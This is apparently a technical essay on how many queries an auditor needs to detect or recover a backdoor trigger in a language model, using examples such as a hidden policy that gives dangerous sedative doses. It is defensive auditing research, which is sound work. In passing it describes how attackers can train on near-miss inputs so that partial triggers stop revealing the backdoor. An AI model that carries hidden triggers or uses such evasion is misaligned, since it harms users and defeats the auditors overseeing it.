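To keep n out of the first term, the algorithm assigns the features at random to k³ bins and gives all features in a bin the same value. With k = 10 there are 1,000 bins, and the chance that any two relevant features share one is at most 4.5%. The algorithm submits random inputs over the bins, looks for pairs with different answers, and repeatedly halves the differences between them to find the bins that matter. It then tries every pattern on those bins and searches each bin for its relevant feature. With only 100 features, the bins are unnecessary.

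Bshouty and Costa's lower bound comes from counting. There are 2 to the power 2ᵏ possible rules on k features, so identifying one takes on the order of 2ᵏ yes-or-no answers. Counting gives a much weaker bound for conjunctions. In the running example, 54 answers would be enough to tell all the candidate triggers apart if each answer could rule out half. But before the first hit, each "safe" answer rules out only about 1 in 1,024 of them. The first "unsafe" answer leaves only 1 in 1,024, because it reveals the required value of every feature that might be in the trigger. After that, the auditor can choose queries that each rule out about half of the remaining candidates.

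### What one recorded incident is worth

If a user reports a conversation that triggered the hidden policy, the auditor can skip the first stage, the search for a triggering input. For a trigger with 40 literals, that search would take about 160 years at 1,000 queries a second, while the remaining 100 queries take a tenth of a second. A complete record of one incident can therefore be more useful than any test set the auditor could feasibly run.

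The record has to include everything the model received, such as earlier messages, attached documents and any instructions from the company running the service. If the trigger depends on something missing from the record, the model may answer safely when the auditor replays the conversation.

Examples of normal behaviour help the auditor much less. Blanc and colleagues consider an auditor who starts from a safe input and wants a short list of its features that guarantees a safe answer. In their hard case, a random conjunction, this auditor needs on the order of 2ᵏ queries, about as many as with no starting input. They also show that even with a triggering input, an auditor who can only observe the model's answers to random inputs still needs exponentially many of them, so the saving depends on being able to choose the follow-up queries.

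Programmers already work backwards from single failures with delta debugging, which shortens a failing input while checking that it still fails. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) illustrates the standard algorithm on a program of eight elements. The algorithm tries removing blocks of four, then two, then one. *DDOR* (2026) applies the method to language models that refuse harmless requests. One model refused to help write a misleading email for a security training exercise, and delta debugging narrowed the cause to the words "create misleading".

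But deleting text can miss part of a trigger. If the medical auditor only deletes words, the shortened prompt will still contain the sedative and the nurse, but it won't show that the absence of a doctor also matters. The auditor also has to add features. One way is to compare the incident with a similar input that the model answered safely. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* does this with software, testing versions between a working scenario and a failing one. If the two inputs differ in eight features, three queries are enough to find one whose presence or absence is part of the trigger.

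### Features that the auditor cannot flip independently

All these counts assume that the auditor can flip any feature without changing the others, but features in real prompts are often connected. If a user says "I'm a nurse at a children's hospital", deleting the sentence removes both the claim to be a nurse and the hint that the patient is a child. If the model then answers safely, the auditor can't tell which change mattered. Rewriting the sentence may separate the two features. But if two features always appear and disappear together, no query can show which one is in the trigger.

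Contradictory prompts are more likely with large blocks. Flipping 50 features at once can easily produce one, and the model may respond to the contradiction instead of the features. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* allows for a third outcome, "unresolved", for tests that neither clearly pass nor clearly fail. An auditor who gets many unresolved results can use smaller blocks, but this takes more queries. *Combinatorial Modeling and Test Case Generation for Industrial Control Software using ACTS* (2018) describes test models that list impossible combinations in advance so that the test generator avoids them. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten instructions for AI agents, instead relies on the text splitting into independent units of meaning. That assumption is more plausible for a list of instructions than for a conversation, where one sentence often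 changes the meaning of another.

### A second trigger that fires during the flips

A model may have more than one trigger, and flipping a feature can switch off one trigger while switching on another. Suppose the medical model also gives a dangerous dose whenever someone mentions a doctor and the patient is a child. The recorded incident involved a nurse, a sedative, a child and no doctor. When the auditor adds a doctor, the first trigger fails but the second fires, so the answer stays unsafe. The auditor wrongly concludes that the doctor doesn't matter and reports the rule as "sedative and nurse".

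*SEDCoT* (2026) describes the same problem in program repair, where delta debugging that checks only whether a program fails can end up with an input that fails for a different reason. Recording the kind of failure helps, but not when both triggers cause the same behaviour. The auditor can also test the recovered rule by keeping its literals fixed and setting all the other features at random. If "sedative and nurse" were the whole trigger, every answer would be unsafe. In this example, about a quarter would be safe, because those queries would involve a doctor and an adult patient. Seventeen such tests have a 99% chance of exposing the mistake.

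Flipping one feature at a time finds no literals if the incident meets two triggers with no literals in common, because each flip leaves at least one trigger intact and every answer stays unsafe. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) solves this for rules in which adding a feature never stops the behaviour. The method starts with no features and uses halving to add back only those it needs, until the behaviour returns. It finds one complete trigger with about log₂ n + 1 queries per literal, however many triggers overlap. That trigger may not be the shortest in the input, and Gupta and Manoj prove that finding the shortest can take at least half of C(n,k) queries, which is nearly 9 trillion with 100 features and ten literals.

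Correctly identifying one trigger doesn't let the auditor find a second one that the incident didn't meet and the flips didn't happen to set off. To find that trigger, the auditor needs another incident or a new search for an input that sets it off.

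## How noise and richer answers change the number of queries

The counts so far assume that one answer shows whether an input triggers the policy. Real answers are often less reliable, which raises the number of queries. They can also contain more information than a yes or no, which can greatly lower it.

### When a triggered model misbehaves only some of the time

Suppose the model answers a triggering input unsafely with probability p and otherwise behaves normally. A random query then exposes the policy with probability p × 2⁻ᵏ, so an auditor needs about 4.6 × 2ᵏ / p queries for a 99% chance of exposing it. In the running example, where k = 10, the auditor needs about 4,700 queries if p = 1 and about 23,600 if p = 0.2. At the 70% rate in Lamerton and Roger's models, the auditor would need about 6,700.

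As long as normal inputs never produce answers that look unsafe, the auditor gains nothing by submitting the same input twice during this search. A safe answer makes it a little less likely that the input is triggering, so a new random input is more likely to get an unsafe answer than a repeat is. Repeats are useless if the model always answers a given input the same way, so that one triggering input in five always gets an unsafe answer and the other four never do.

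Once the auditor has a triggering input and starts flipping its features, they need to repeat queries, because a safe answer may mean either that the flip broke the trigger or that the model answered safely by chance. With p = 0.2, a flip that leaves the trigger intact has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing 42 safe answers in a row, while a single unsafe answer proves that the trigger still holds. The ten flips that break the trigger therefore take 42 queries each, and the other 90 take about five each. The total is about 870 queries instead of 100, still far fewer than the 23,600 for the search.

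### When normal answers sometimes look unsafe

Suppose that 1% of normal answers also look unsafe, perhaps because the program that grades them makes mistakes. In 23,600 random queries, the auditor would see about 236 false alarms and about five unsafe answers caused by the hidden policy. Only about 2% of the unsafe-looking answers would come from triggering inputs, so the auditor has to repeat inputs to identify the triggering ones. This works only if the mistakes vary from one repeat to the next.

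*The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations* (Malloy, Tang and Nowak, 2012) analyses the general form of this problem, a search through many noisy sources of which a few are unusual. The approach that needs the fewest queries is to query each new input once, drop it if the answer looks safe, and repeat only the suspicious ones. For example, the auditor could repeat each suspicious input 40 times and accept it as triggering if at least five of the repeats look unsafe. In the running example, finding a triggering input this way takes about 7,800 queries on average, compared with 5,120 if there were no false alarms. More than 99% of accepted inputs are triggering. To have a 99% chance of finding a triggering input, the auditor needs about 36,000 queries.

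No method can do much better. Malloy and colleagues prove that a reliable search for a rare source needs at least about 1/(density × D) queries on average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence one answer gives for telling normal inputs from triggering ones. Here D is 0.18, so the minimum is about 5,700 queries.

An auditor who repeats every input the same number of times needs many more queries. Malloy and colleagues' bound for such methods gives an average of at least about 23,000 queries if the auditor accepts a 1% risk of naming the wrong input. Each input needs more tests when the trigger is rarer, because false alarms must become rarer than triggering inputs. This multiplies the number of queries by about log(1/density). The SETI project, which searches for radio signals from other civilisations, similarly avoids the extra tests. It tests a frequency up to five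 times but moves on as soon as one reading falls below a threshold.

The number of queries rises steeply when triggered and normal answers are similar. Suppose a model's answers favour one political side 55% of the time on triggering inputs and 45% of the time on others. The auditor can keep a score for each input, adding one for each answer that favours that side and subtracting one for any other. If the score falls below zero, the auditor moves to a new input, and if it reaches a high threshold, the search ends. If 1 in 1,024 inputs is triggering, this takes about 56,000 queries on average.

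These methods work best when the auditor knows the density and both error rates, which is unlikely in a real audit. Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, show that not knowing them adds few queries when triggered answers stand out clearly. When the answers don't stand out, and the auditor repeats every input a fixed number of times, the number of queries grows with the square of 1/D instead of with 1/D. The paper also gives adaptive methods that don't require these values and come within logarithmic factors of the fewest possible queries.

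### Searching a known list of candidates

An auditor may have a list of policies that the model could be following and want to know which one it is. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove a limit on this kind of search. There are M candidates, all equally likely. Whatever the auditor submits, all but at most b of them would give the same ordinary answer. After q queries, the auditor's chance of naming the right candidate is at most

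(qb + 1) / M.

To prove this, suppose first that the auditor uses no randomness. The q queries can expose at most qb candidates, and the true one is among them with probability at most qb/M. If it is not among them, every answer is ordinary and at least M − qb candidates fit the answers equally well, so the auditor can only guess and is right with probability 1/(M − qb). This case has probability (M − qb)/M, so it adds 1/M to the chance of success, which gives the formula. The same averaging argument as for clean answers extends the bound to randomised auditors.

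In one example that reaches the limit, an agent starts at a junction and is sent down one of M corridors at random. The policies all earn the same reward and behave identically, except that each takes an unusual action in its own corridor. A query about one corridor can expose only one policy, so b = 1. With 1,024 corridors, the auditor needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of success.

In the running example, the formula agrees with the earlier bound for clean answers. A longer feature list adds candidate triggers, but each input still satisfies the same share of them, so M/b stays at 1,024.

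A large number of candidates therefore doesn't make auditing hard by itself. Shihab and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that crosses an N × N grid by a shortest path between opposite corners. The number of such paths grows exponentially with N, but the auditor can learn the whole path in 2N − 2 queries by asking which way the agent goes from the first square, then from the next, and so on. On an 8 × 8 grid, 14 queries distinguish 3,432 paths, and on a 50 × 50 grid, 98 queries distinguish about 2.5 × 10²⁸. Half the paths go right from the first square and half go down, so either answer rules out half the candidates, while an ordinary answer in the corridor example rules out only one.

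Noise increases the number of queries that a corridor-type search needs. Suppose at most one of M candidate triggers is active, and each query returns a randomly drawn action. Shihab and colleagues prove that deciding whether one is active takes on the order of M/β queries, where β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between normal and triggered actions. If the auditor spreads n queries over M candidates, each candidate gets n/M queries on average, which provide about nβ/M units of evidence about it. When nβ/M is far below 1, the answers from a model with an active trigger look almost the same as those from a clean one.

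If the active trigger raises the probability of an action from 50% to 54% and there are 1,024 candidates, the number of queries needed is on the order of 640,000, according to the paper. If the probability rises only to 52%, the number is 2.56 million, because halving the shift quadruples the count. Scanning the candidates in practice can take more queries, about 22 million in the first case by a conservative estimate, because some harmless candidates will look suspicious by chance.

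The bound is weak when the signal is strong. For an agent playing a simplified version of the video game Breakout, with 1,000 candidate trigger screens, the bound is only 278 queries. An auditor who checked 278 of those screens would miss the trigger about 72% of the time.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, give a sharper count for the case where each answer is wrong with a known probability r. Deciding whether any of n candidates is active, with an error probability of at most δ, takes about

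n ln(1/δ) / [(1 − 2r) ln((1 − r)/r)]

queries on average, and the formula becomes exact as δ shrinks towards zero. For 1,024 candidates and δ = 1%, this is about 2,700 queries if 10% of answers are wrong and about 58,000 if 40% are. The method starts with even odds on each candidate, updates them after every answer, and stops when the probability that the candidate is active falls below δ or rises above 1 − δ. A second procedure then rechecks any candidates that passed.

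### What a wrong label can reveal

A yes-or-no answer discards anything else in the output. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) shows how much this can matter for backdoored image classifiers. Each classifier returns a target label when an image carries the right patch. The auditor knows that the classifier is one of H possible versions, has a list of H patches, and needs to find the patch that works.

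The paper constructs two families of classifiers, called FAST and SLOW. Each patch works on the same version in both families, so attack success is identical. For any patch, each label also appears equally often across the versions of the two families. The numbers of queries that guarantee success are nevertheless very different:

| Versions (H) | FAST, full labels | SLOW, full labels | Either family, yes or no only |
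|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

In general, FAST takes log₂(2H/3) queries, SLOW takes H/3 − 1, and yes-or-no answers take H − 1.

The difference comes from which versions share a wrong label. When H = 24, there are 16 main versions and eight others. Eight of the patches never work on a main version, but each makes half of the main versions return one wrong label and the other half return a different wrong label. In FAST, the main versions are numbered 0 to 15, and the wrong label reveals one binary digit of the version's number. Four patches reveal all four digits, cutting the 16 possibilities to eight, then four, two and one.

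In SLOW, each of these patches separates one version from the other seven in the first half of the list. It does the same in the second half with the two labels swapped, which keeps the totals equal. The first answer still cuts 16 possibilities to eight. The second can leave six because it mostly repeats the same split. After that, each query may eliminate only one, in which case seven queries are necessary. With yes-or-no answers, the two wrong labels look the same, so each query tests a single version.

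Hwang and Seok also consider versions with two working patches each. For H = 24, the counts fall to three, four and eleven, so the gap doesn't depend on having only one working trigger.

To check that real networks can behave this way, Hwang and Seok trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The patches were 4 × 4 pixel patterns in a corner of the image. For H = 12, 24 and 48, all 6,048 tested answers matched the planned labels. Every working patch succeeded on at least 99.97% of 9,000 test images, and no other patch reached 90%. The query counts in the table therefore apply exactly to the trained networks. But Hwang and Seok trained the networks to produce specific wrong labels that they had chosen, so the check doesn't show that ordinary backdoors leak this much information.

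Another of their experiments suggests that the extra information can be hard to use. They ran one search program on three types of backdoor, with and without the wrong labels. After 32,768 queries, it had found a working trigger for a standard backdoor in 89% of trials with the labels and 87% without. For a type designed to resist such searches, the rates were 7.5% and 8.3%. An ideal auditor can never do worse with the labels, because it can ignore them, but this program did not consistently do better with them.

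The program never found a working trigger for the third type of backdoor. The training data for that backdoor included correctly labeled images with one of the trigger's nine pixels missing. This suggests that the program's success on the standard backdoor depended on partly correct triggers having some effect.

### Partial signals from language models

With partial signals, an auditor might not need exponentially many queries to find a trigger. Suppose each answer showed how many of the trigger's literals the input met, perhaps because the model's refusals became slightly softer with each one. The auditor could start from any input, flip each feature in turn and see whether the number rose, fell or stayed the same. This would recover the whole rule in 101 queries in the running example, and also for a trigger with 40 literals, where random search takes about 5 trillion queries. Even a signal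 that appeared only when at least nine of ten literals held would help, because 427 random queries would have a 99% chance of producing it at least once.

Some planted backdoors respond to partial triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat a hateful sentence when the prompt contains a trigger of five tokens (short pieces of text). They then tested the models on random selections of those tokens. In one small model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Larger Llama models often responded to three or more, while Phi models were less susceptible. Finding the backdoor in the small model or the larger Llama models is therefore much easier than the trigger's length suggests.

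A trigger may also still work when its words are changed or reordered. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports harmful answers to trigger words that differ from those used in training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth worked 70%. This reduces the number of guesses needed by at most a factor of six, because all three words still have to be right.

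The design of a trigger affects how often the planted behaviour appears without it. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), models trained with short medical phrases as triggers often showed the behaviour when the phrases were absent, while models trained with long, structured triggers still distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The paper does not establish why. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could use further training to stop inputs that nearly match the trigger from setting off the behaviour.

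The text a model writes may contain hints about its trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. One conversation began with "What is Python?" and drifted to a request for database credentials, one step before a trigger appeared. However, 80% of the user messages in the training data were triggers, which makes them unusually likely to appear. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 unprompted texts from a model whose trigger is a user's obsession with Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a book title and would not have set off the behaviour.

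Some companies' programming interfaces provide token probabilities, which can reveal changes too small to see in the text. If a partly met trigger raises the probability of a word from 50% to 52%, an auditor who can read the probability sees the change in one query, while one who sees only the chosen word needs about 13,500 repeats to tell 50% from 52% with a 1% error rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a full trigger makes a model's output more predictable, especially when the hidden behaviour is a fixed sentence.

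An auditor who can see the model's probabilities can also search for the hidden behaviour instead of its trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes BAIT, a scanner that tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the start of a hidden sentence and checks whether the model continues it with unusually high probability. This can work because training on a fixed sentence teaches the model to predict each word from the words before it. The number of queries depends on vocabulary size, often more than 32,000 tokens, not trigger length. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, BAIT caught between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in the three model families where it finished within a day. It cannot find behaviours without a fixed wording, such as writing insecure code in many different ways.

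An auditor who already has the output scores that a trigger produces can search backwards from them to find the trigger. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports recovering planted triggers this way in fewer than 1,000 search steps. An auditor who has never seen the hidden behaviour does not have these scores.

None of these methods helps if the trigger is a strict conjunction and the model's outputs, including token probabilities, exactly match a clean model's on every input that doesn't satisfy the trigger. An input that meets all but one of the k literals then looks the same to the auditor as one that meets none, and the number of queries still grows exponentially with k. Training is unlikely to produce an exact match, because it changes weights that the model uses for all its answers. But small differences from a clean model help the auditor only if they depend on how much of the trigger an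 input meets, and training on near misses can suppress that pattern in the outputs. An auditor with white-box access may still find the pattern in the model's internal activations.

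## Decision trees, juntas and policies with several triggers

The policies in the previous sections mostly had a single conjunction as their trigger, but a real policy may branch. Suppose the medical model's behaviour depends first on whether the user claims to be a nurse. For nurses, the model recommends a dangerous dose if the request concerns a sedative and nobody mentions a doctor. For everyone else, it does so if the patient is a child and the request concerns a painkiller. This rule is a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time and gives its answer at the leaf it reaches:

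| Claims to be a nurse? | Second test | Third test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | sedative | no doctor | unsafe |
| yes | sedative | doctor | safe |
| yes | no sedative | none | safe |
| no | child | painkiller | unsafe |
| no | child | no painkiller | safe |
| no | no child | none | safe |

The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path, which is three here. The whole tree depends on five features, so it is a 5-junta. A tree of depth 10 can depend on up to 1,023 features, because each branch can test different ones.

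A conjunction of k literals is a k-junta because it depends on only k features. It is also a decision tree of depth k, because a tree can test the literals in turn, outputting "safe" as soon as one fails and "unsafe" if none does. Any method that learns every k-junta or every depth-k tree therefore also learns every k-literal conjunction, so it needs at least as many queries as learning those conjunctions requires.

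Detecting a branching policy of depth d takes no more inputs than detecting a single trigger with d literals. Bshouty proves that a list of inputs exposes every depth-d tree with a reachable unsafe leaf if and only if the list is a universal set for d features. The path to an unsafe leaf tests at most d features, and a universal set contains an input with the right values for all of them. So the 43,000 random inputs that have a 99% chance of catching every ten-literal trigger over 100 features have the same chance of catching every such tree of depth 10. Branching can also make a policy easier to detect. The tree above is unsafe on a quarter of uniformly random inputs, while its first trigger alone fires on an eighth.

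### Learning juntas and trees exactly

Bshouty describes Peter Damaschke's simple adaptive method for learning a k-junta. The auditor submits a universal set and looks for two inputs with different answers. The auditor then repeatedly halves the set of features on which they differ, as in the search for a trigger's literals, until one relevant feature is found. Next, the auditor looks for two inputs that agree on every relevant feature found so far but have different answers, and halves again. When no such pair remains, the auditor already has the rule's output for every pattern of the relevant features. In the running example, the universal set takes about 43,000 random queries and the halving takes at most 70.

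An auditor who fixes all queries in advance needs a richer list, because they have no second stage in which to work out which features caused a difference. Bshouty and Costa prove that a list of 2k × 2ᵏ⁺¹ × ln(2n) inputs is enough, which is about 217,000 in the running example. This is still on the order of k 2ᵏ log n, the same order as the best known bound for adaptive methods that use no randomness.

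Trees need more queries, and Bshouty gives a short argument for an upper limit. For any two different trees of depth d, attaching a copy of the second to every leaf of the first makes a tree of depth at most 2d that outputs whether the two originals disagree. A universal set for 2d features therefore contains an input on which they disagree, so the answers on the whole set identify the correct tree. In the running example, the union bound guarantees such a set with about 65 million inputs, compared with 38,300 for detecting a tree of depth 10.

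That count doesn't include the computation needed to find the one tree that fits 65 million answers. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour, and later Vitaly Feldman, found methods whose running time is polynomial in 2ᵈ and n. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, reduced the number of queries for randomised and deterministic auditors. The table omits factors that grow more slowly than those shown.

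| Method | Randomised? | Order of queries | Largest power of 2 when d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman | yes | 2²ᵈ log n | 1 million |
| Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon | yes | 2²ᵈ + 2ᵈ log n | 1 million |
| Kushilevitz and Mansour | no | 2¹⁸ᵈ log n | 10⁵⁴ |
| Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon | no | 2^(5.83d) + 2²ᵈ log n | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Minimum for any method | either | 2ᵈ log n | 1,024 |

The bound for Kushilevitz and Mansour's deterministic method is useless in the running example because it exceeds the total number of inputs, 2¹⁰⁰. Avoiding randomness takes many queries here. Nobody has closed the gap between 2ᵈ and 2²ᵈ for randomised methods.

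Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon's randomised method takes two rounds. It groups the features into random bins, as Bshouty and Costa's junta algorithm does, learns the tree over the bins with Feldman's method, and then searches the relevant bins. It needs 8V² bins, where V is the largest number of features the tree could depend on. A tree of depth 10 can depend on about 1,000 features, so the method would use more than 8 million bins. It saves queries only if the auditor's list of features is much longer than that.

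*Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) gives a much smaller query count for a related problem, in which every leaf of the tree has its own label. For a decision list, a tree in which each test either ends at a leaf or leads to the next test, the count grows only with the square of the number of leaves. A conjunction is a decision list, so if the model's answer revealed which literal failed first, an auditor could recover a trigger of 40 literals over 100 features with on the order of 340,000 queries. Random search needs about 5 trillion to trigger it once. But an ordinary hidden policy gives the same safe answer at every leaf except the last, so the auditor cannot tell how close an input came to triggering the policy.

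### The Fourier method

Kushilevitz and Mansour's method works on any tree without first guessing its shape. It expresses the rule as a weighted sum of parities, finds the parities with nonzero weights, and uses them to rebuild the rule.

A parity χ_S looks only at the features in a set S. It equals +1 when an even number of them are present and −1 when an odd number are. If T(x) is 1 on triggering inputs and 0 on all others, then

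T(x) = Σ w(S) χ_S(x), where w(S) is the average of T(x) χ_S(x) over all inputs.

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets of features, but for a short conjunction nearly all the weights are zero. Take the trigger "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0", for a sedative, a nurse and no doctor. The parity χ₁ is −1 when x₁ is present and +1 when it is absent, so (1 − χ₁)/2 is 1 exactly when the first literal holds. The second literal is (1 − χ₂)/2, and the third, which requires absence, is (1 + χ₃)/2. Multiplying all three gives

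T = (1 − χ₁ − χ₂ + χ₃ + χ₁₂ − χ₁₃ − χ₂₃ + χ₁₂₃) / 8,

where χ₁₂ is the parity of features 1 and 2, and so on. On a triggering input, all eight terms in the brackets equal +1, so T = 1. On any other input, four equal +1 and four equal −1, so T = 0. In general, multiplying k such fractions gives 2ᵏ nonzero weights, each of size 2⁻ᵏ. In the running example, there are 1,024 weights of size 1/1,024, and all the other parities have weight zero.

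Checking every parity would take far too long, so the method searches by halving. Suppose the auditor's list also includes x₄, whether it is Monday. Eight of the 16 parities now involve x₄. Their squared weights add up to zero, so the auditor drops all eight at once. The squared weights of the other eight add up to 1/8. Splitting these by x₁ gives two groups with 1/16 each, so the auditor keeps both and splits them by x₂ and then x₃. This leaves eight groups of one parity each.

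The auditor can estimate a group's total without knowing the individual weights. All the parities in a group contain the same subset of the features considered so far. The auditor draws two inputs with independent random values on all the features considered so far and the same random values on the rest. For each input, the auditor multiplies the model's answer by the parity of the group's subset, then multiplies the two results together. The average of this product over many such pairs estimates the group's total.

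Once the auditor knows the nonzero weights, they can use the formula to predict the answer to any input. For a conjunction, they can also read the literals from the weights of the single-feature parities. In the example, χ₁ and χ₂ have negative weights because their features must be present, while χ₃ has a positive weight because its feature must be absent.

The method needs many samples because the weights are small. An average of q random terms between −1 and 1 can have a typical error of 1/√q. To distinguish a weight of 2⁻ᵏ from zero, the auditor needs an error much smaller than 2⁻ᵏ, so q must be on the order of 2²ᵏ. For k = 10 and a typical error of a quarter of the weight, this takes about 17 million samples. The auditor can use the same samples for many parities.

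This calculation covers rules whose answers are often unsafe, which a general method must allow for. For a single conjunction, almost every term in the average is zero, so the typical error is only about √(2⁻ᵏ/q), and about 16,000 samples give the same precision for k = 10. The method still needs the initial search, because every estimate is zero until a query triggers the policy.

The halving search needs even more samples than estimating known weights. For a tree of depth d, a squared weight can be as small as 2⁻²ᵈ, and distinguishing it from zero takes on the order of 2⁴ᵈ samples. Up to about 2²ᵈ groups can remain after each of the n splits, so the search needs on the order of 2⁶ᵈ × n samples in total. This matches the bound that Bshouty gives for the randomised version.

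Feldman's method avoids this search and can choose all its queries in advance. Flipping a set of features in every input reverses the sign of a parity's weight if the parity contains an odd number of those features, and leaves the sign unchanged otherwise. Testing the sign with on the order of d log n well-chosen sets is therefore enough to identify every feature in a parity of at most d features.

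### Policies with several separate triggers

A model with s triggers misbehaves whenever an input meets at least one of them. Logicians call such a rule an s-term DNF (disjunctive normal form), an "or" of s conjunctions. Every decision tree can take this form, with one conjunction for each path to an unsafe leaf, and the tree at the start of this section has two such paths.

Extra triggers make the policy easier to detect but harder to recover in full. Suppose a model has three triggers with ten literals each. About 5,800 random queries have at least a 99% chance of setting off all three at least once, compared with 4,700 for one trigger. If flipping features never sets off another trigger, recovering all three then takes at most 210 more queries. But if the third trigger has 20 literals, the auditor needs about 4.8 million random queries to find it, and finding the first two gives no evidence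 that it exists.

To be certain of recovering every trigger, the auditor needs a longer list. Bshouty wrote in a 2017 survey that nobody had studied exact learning of general DNF from membership queries alone, but the survey's argument for triggers without absence literals also gives a bound for general triggers. Suppose two candidate policies each have at most s triggers of at most k literals, and some input is unsafe under the first but safe under the second. The input meets one of the first policy's triggers, which fixes at most k features. It also fails at least one literal in each of the second policy's triggers, which fixes at most s more. Any input with the same values on these k + s features separates the two policies, so a universal set for k + s features can identify the correct one. With three triggers of ten literals over 100 features, about 373,000 queries are enough.

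When no literal requires a feature to be absent, one query with all features present is enough for detection. But that input satisfies every trigger at once, so the response doesn't show which features any particular trigger requires. To recover a particular trigger, the auditor must find an input that satisfies that trigger and no other. For three triggers of ten literals each over 100 features, the lower bound in Bshouty's survey is on the order of 200 queries. For 100 such triggers, it is on the order of 3 million.

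### What equivalence queries would add

With equivalence queries, the auditor would no longer have to search for triggering inputs. Suppose again that no literal requires a feature to be absent. The auditor first proposes that the model is always safe and receives a triggering input as a counterexample. The auditor then removes the input's features one at a time, putting a feature back if the answer becomes safe without it. The remaining features form one complete trigger. The auditor next proposes that the model is unsafe only on this trigger, and any counterexample must meet another one. For three triggers and 100 features, this takes four equivalence queries and at most 300 membership queries, however many literals the triggers have. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) credits the method to Angluin, who adapted it from Valiant. Efficient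 methods using both kinds of query also exist for decision trees, for DNF in which each feature appears at most twice, and for DNF in which each trigger has at most one absence literal.

General DNF is harder. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Steven Rudich found a method that uses both kinds of query and takes time polynomial in n and 2ˢ for s triggers. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) made the first improvement since then, reducing 2ˢ to roughly 2^√s. Both methods search for a "stem" of each trigger, a part that contains all but a limited number of its literals. Each attempt finds a stem with probability about 2⁻ˢ in Blum and Rudich's method and roughly 2^(−√s) in the new one, which then fits a weighted vote over combinations of a stem and a few extra features. The rough figures omit logarithmic factors in the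 exponent. For 25 triggers, √s × log₂ s is about 23, nearly as large as s, so the improvement matters mainly for policies with many more triggers.

Neither bound grows exponentially with the number of literals in a trigger, because the equivalence queries supply the triggering inputs. Nobody can answer such queries about a real model without already knowing the trigger. User reports can act as counterexamples, but the absence of reports does not confirm the auditor's rule, because users may not have encountered the remaining triggers.

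An auditor who knows a limit on the policy's complexity can replace an equivalence query with a universal set. If both the proposed rule and the true one have at most three triggers of at most ten literals each, the 373,000 inputs described above will contain a counterexample whenever one exists. However, the auditor again needs exponentially many membership queries, and the guarantee fails if the model has a fourth trigger or one with more than ten literals.

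### Testing for a junta

An auditor may only want to know whether a model's behaviour is a k-junta, meaning a rule that depends on at most k features. In *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing*, Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017) require a tester to accept every k-junta with probability at least 5/6, and to reject with at least the same probability any rule that differs from every k-junta on at least a share ε of inputs. The tester may give either verdict on a rule that is not a k-junta but is closer to one than that.

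Typical testers assign the features to bins at random and look for bins where changing the features' values can change the answer. Finding k + 1 such bins proves that more than k features matter. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, because the tester never has to identify the features inside the bins. The best adaptive tester that Chen and colleagues cite uses on the order of k log k + k/ε queries. For k = 20 and ε = 1%, this is about 2,000, while learning a 20-junta takes at least a million. Chen and colleagues prove that non-adaptive testers need more, on the order of k^(3/2)/ε, or about 9,000 here.

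Junta testing needs few queries because it ignores small differences, so it can miss a hidden policy with a long trigger. A conjunction of 20 literals differs from "always safe" on only about one input in a million. "Always safe" depends on no features, so it is a k-junta for every k. A tester with ε = 1% may therefore report that the model depends on at most ten features when its policy depends on 20. A thousand random queries have only about a 0.1% chance of triggering the policy. To be sure of detecting a trigger of k literals, the auditor has to set ε to 2⁻ᵏ or less, and the 1/ε term then raises the number of queries back to what random search needs to find the trigger.

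*Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) reduces the number of queries to the order of k 2ᵏ + 1/ε. For k = 10 and ε of one in a million, this is about 1 million queries instead of 10 million. The tester draws about log₂(1/ε) random inputs and checks all the combinations it can make from them. It works out the values of the relevant features only for the original inputs, because those values determine the values in every combination. No tester can use fewer than about 1/ε queries, so this count is close to the minimum when ε is very small.

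Junta testing is much harder with noise, when the tester must also accept models that are close to a k-junta, such as one whose answers differ from a k-junta's on 1% of inputs. According to *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (2026), the best known adaptive tester needs a number of queries that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of k. Nobody has shown whether a number polynomial in k would be enough, even to separate rules within 1% of a k-junta from rules at least 49% away.

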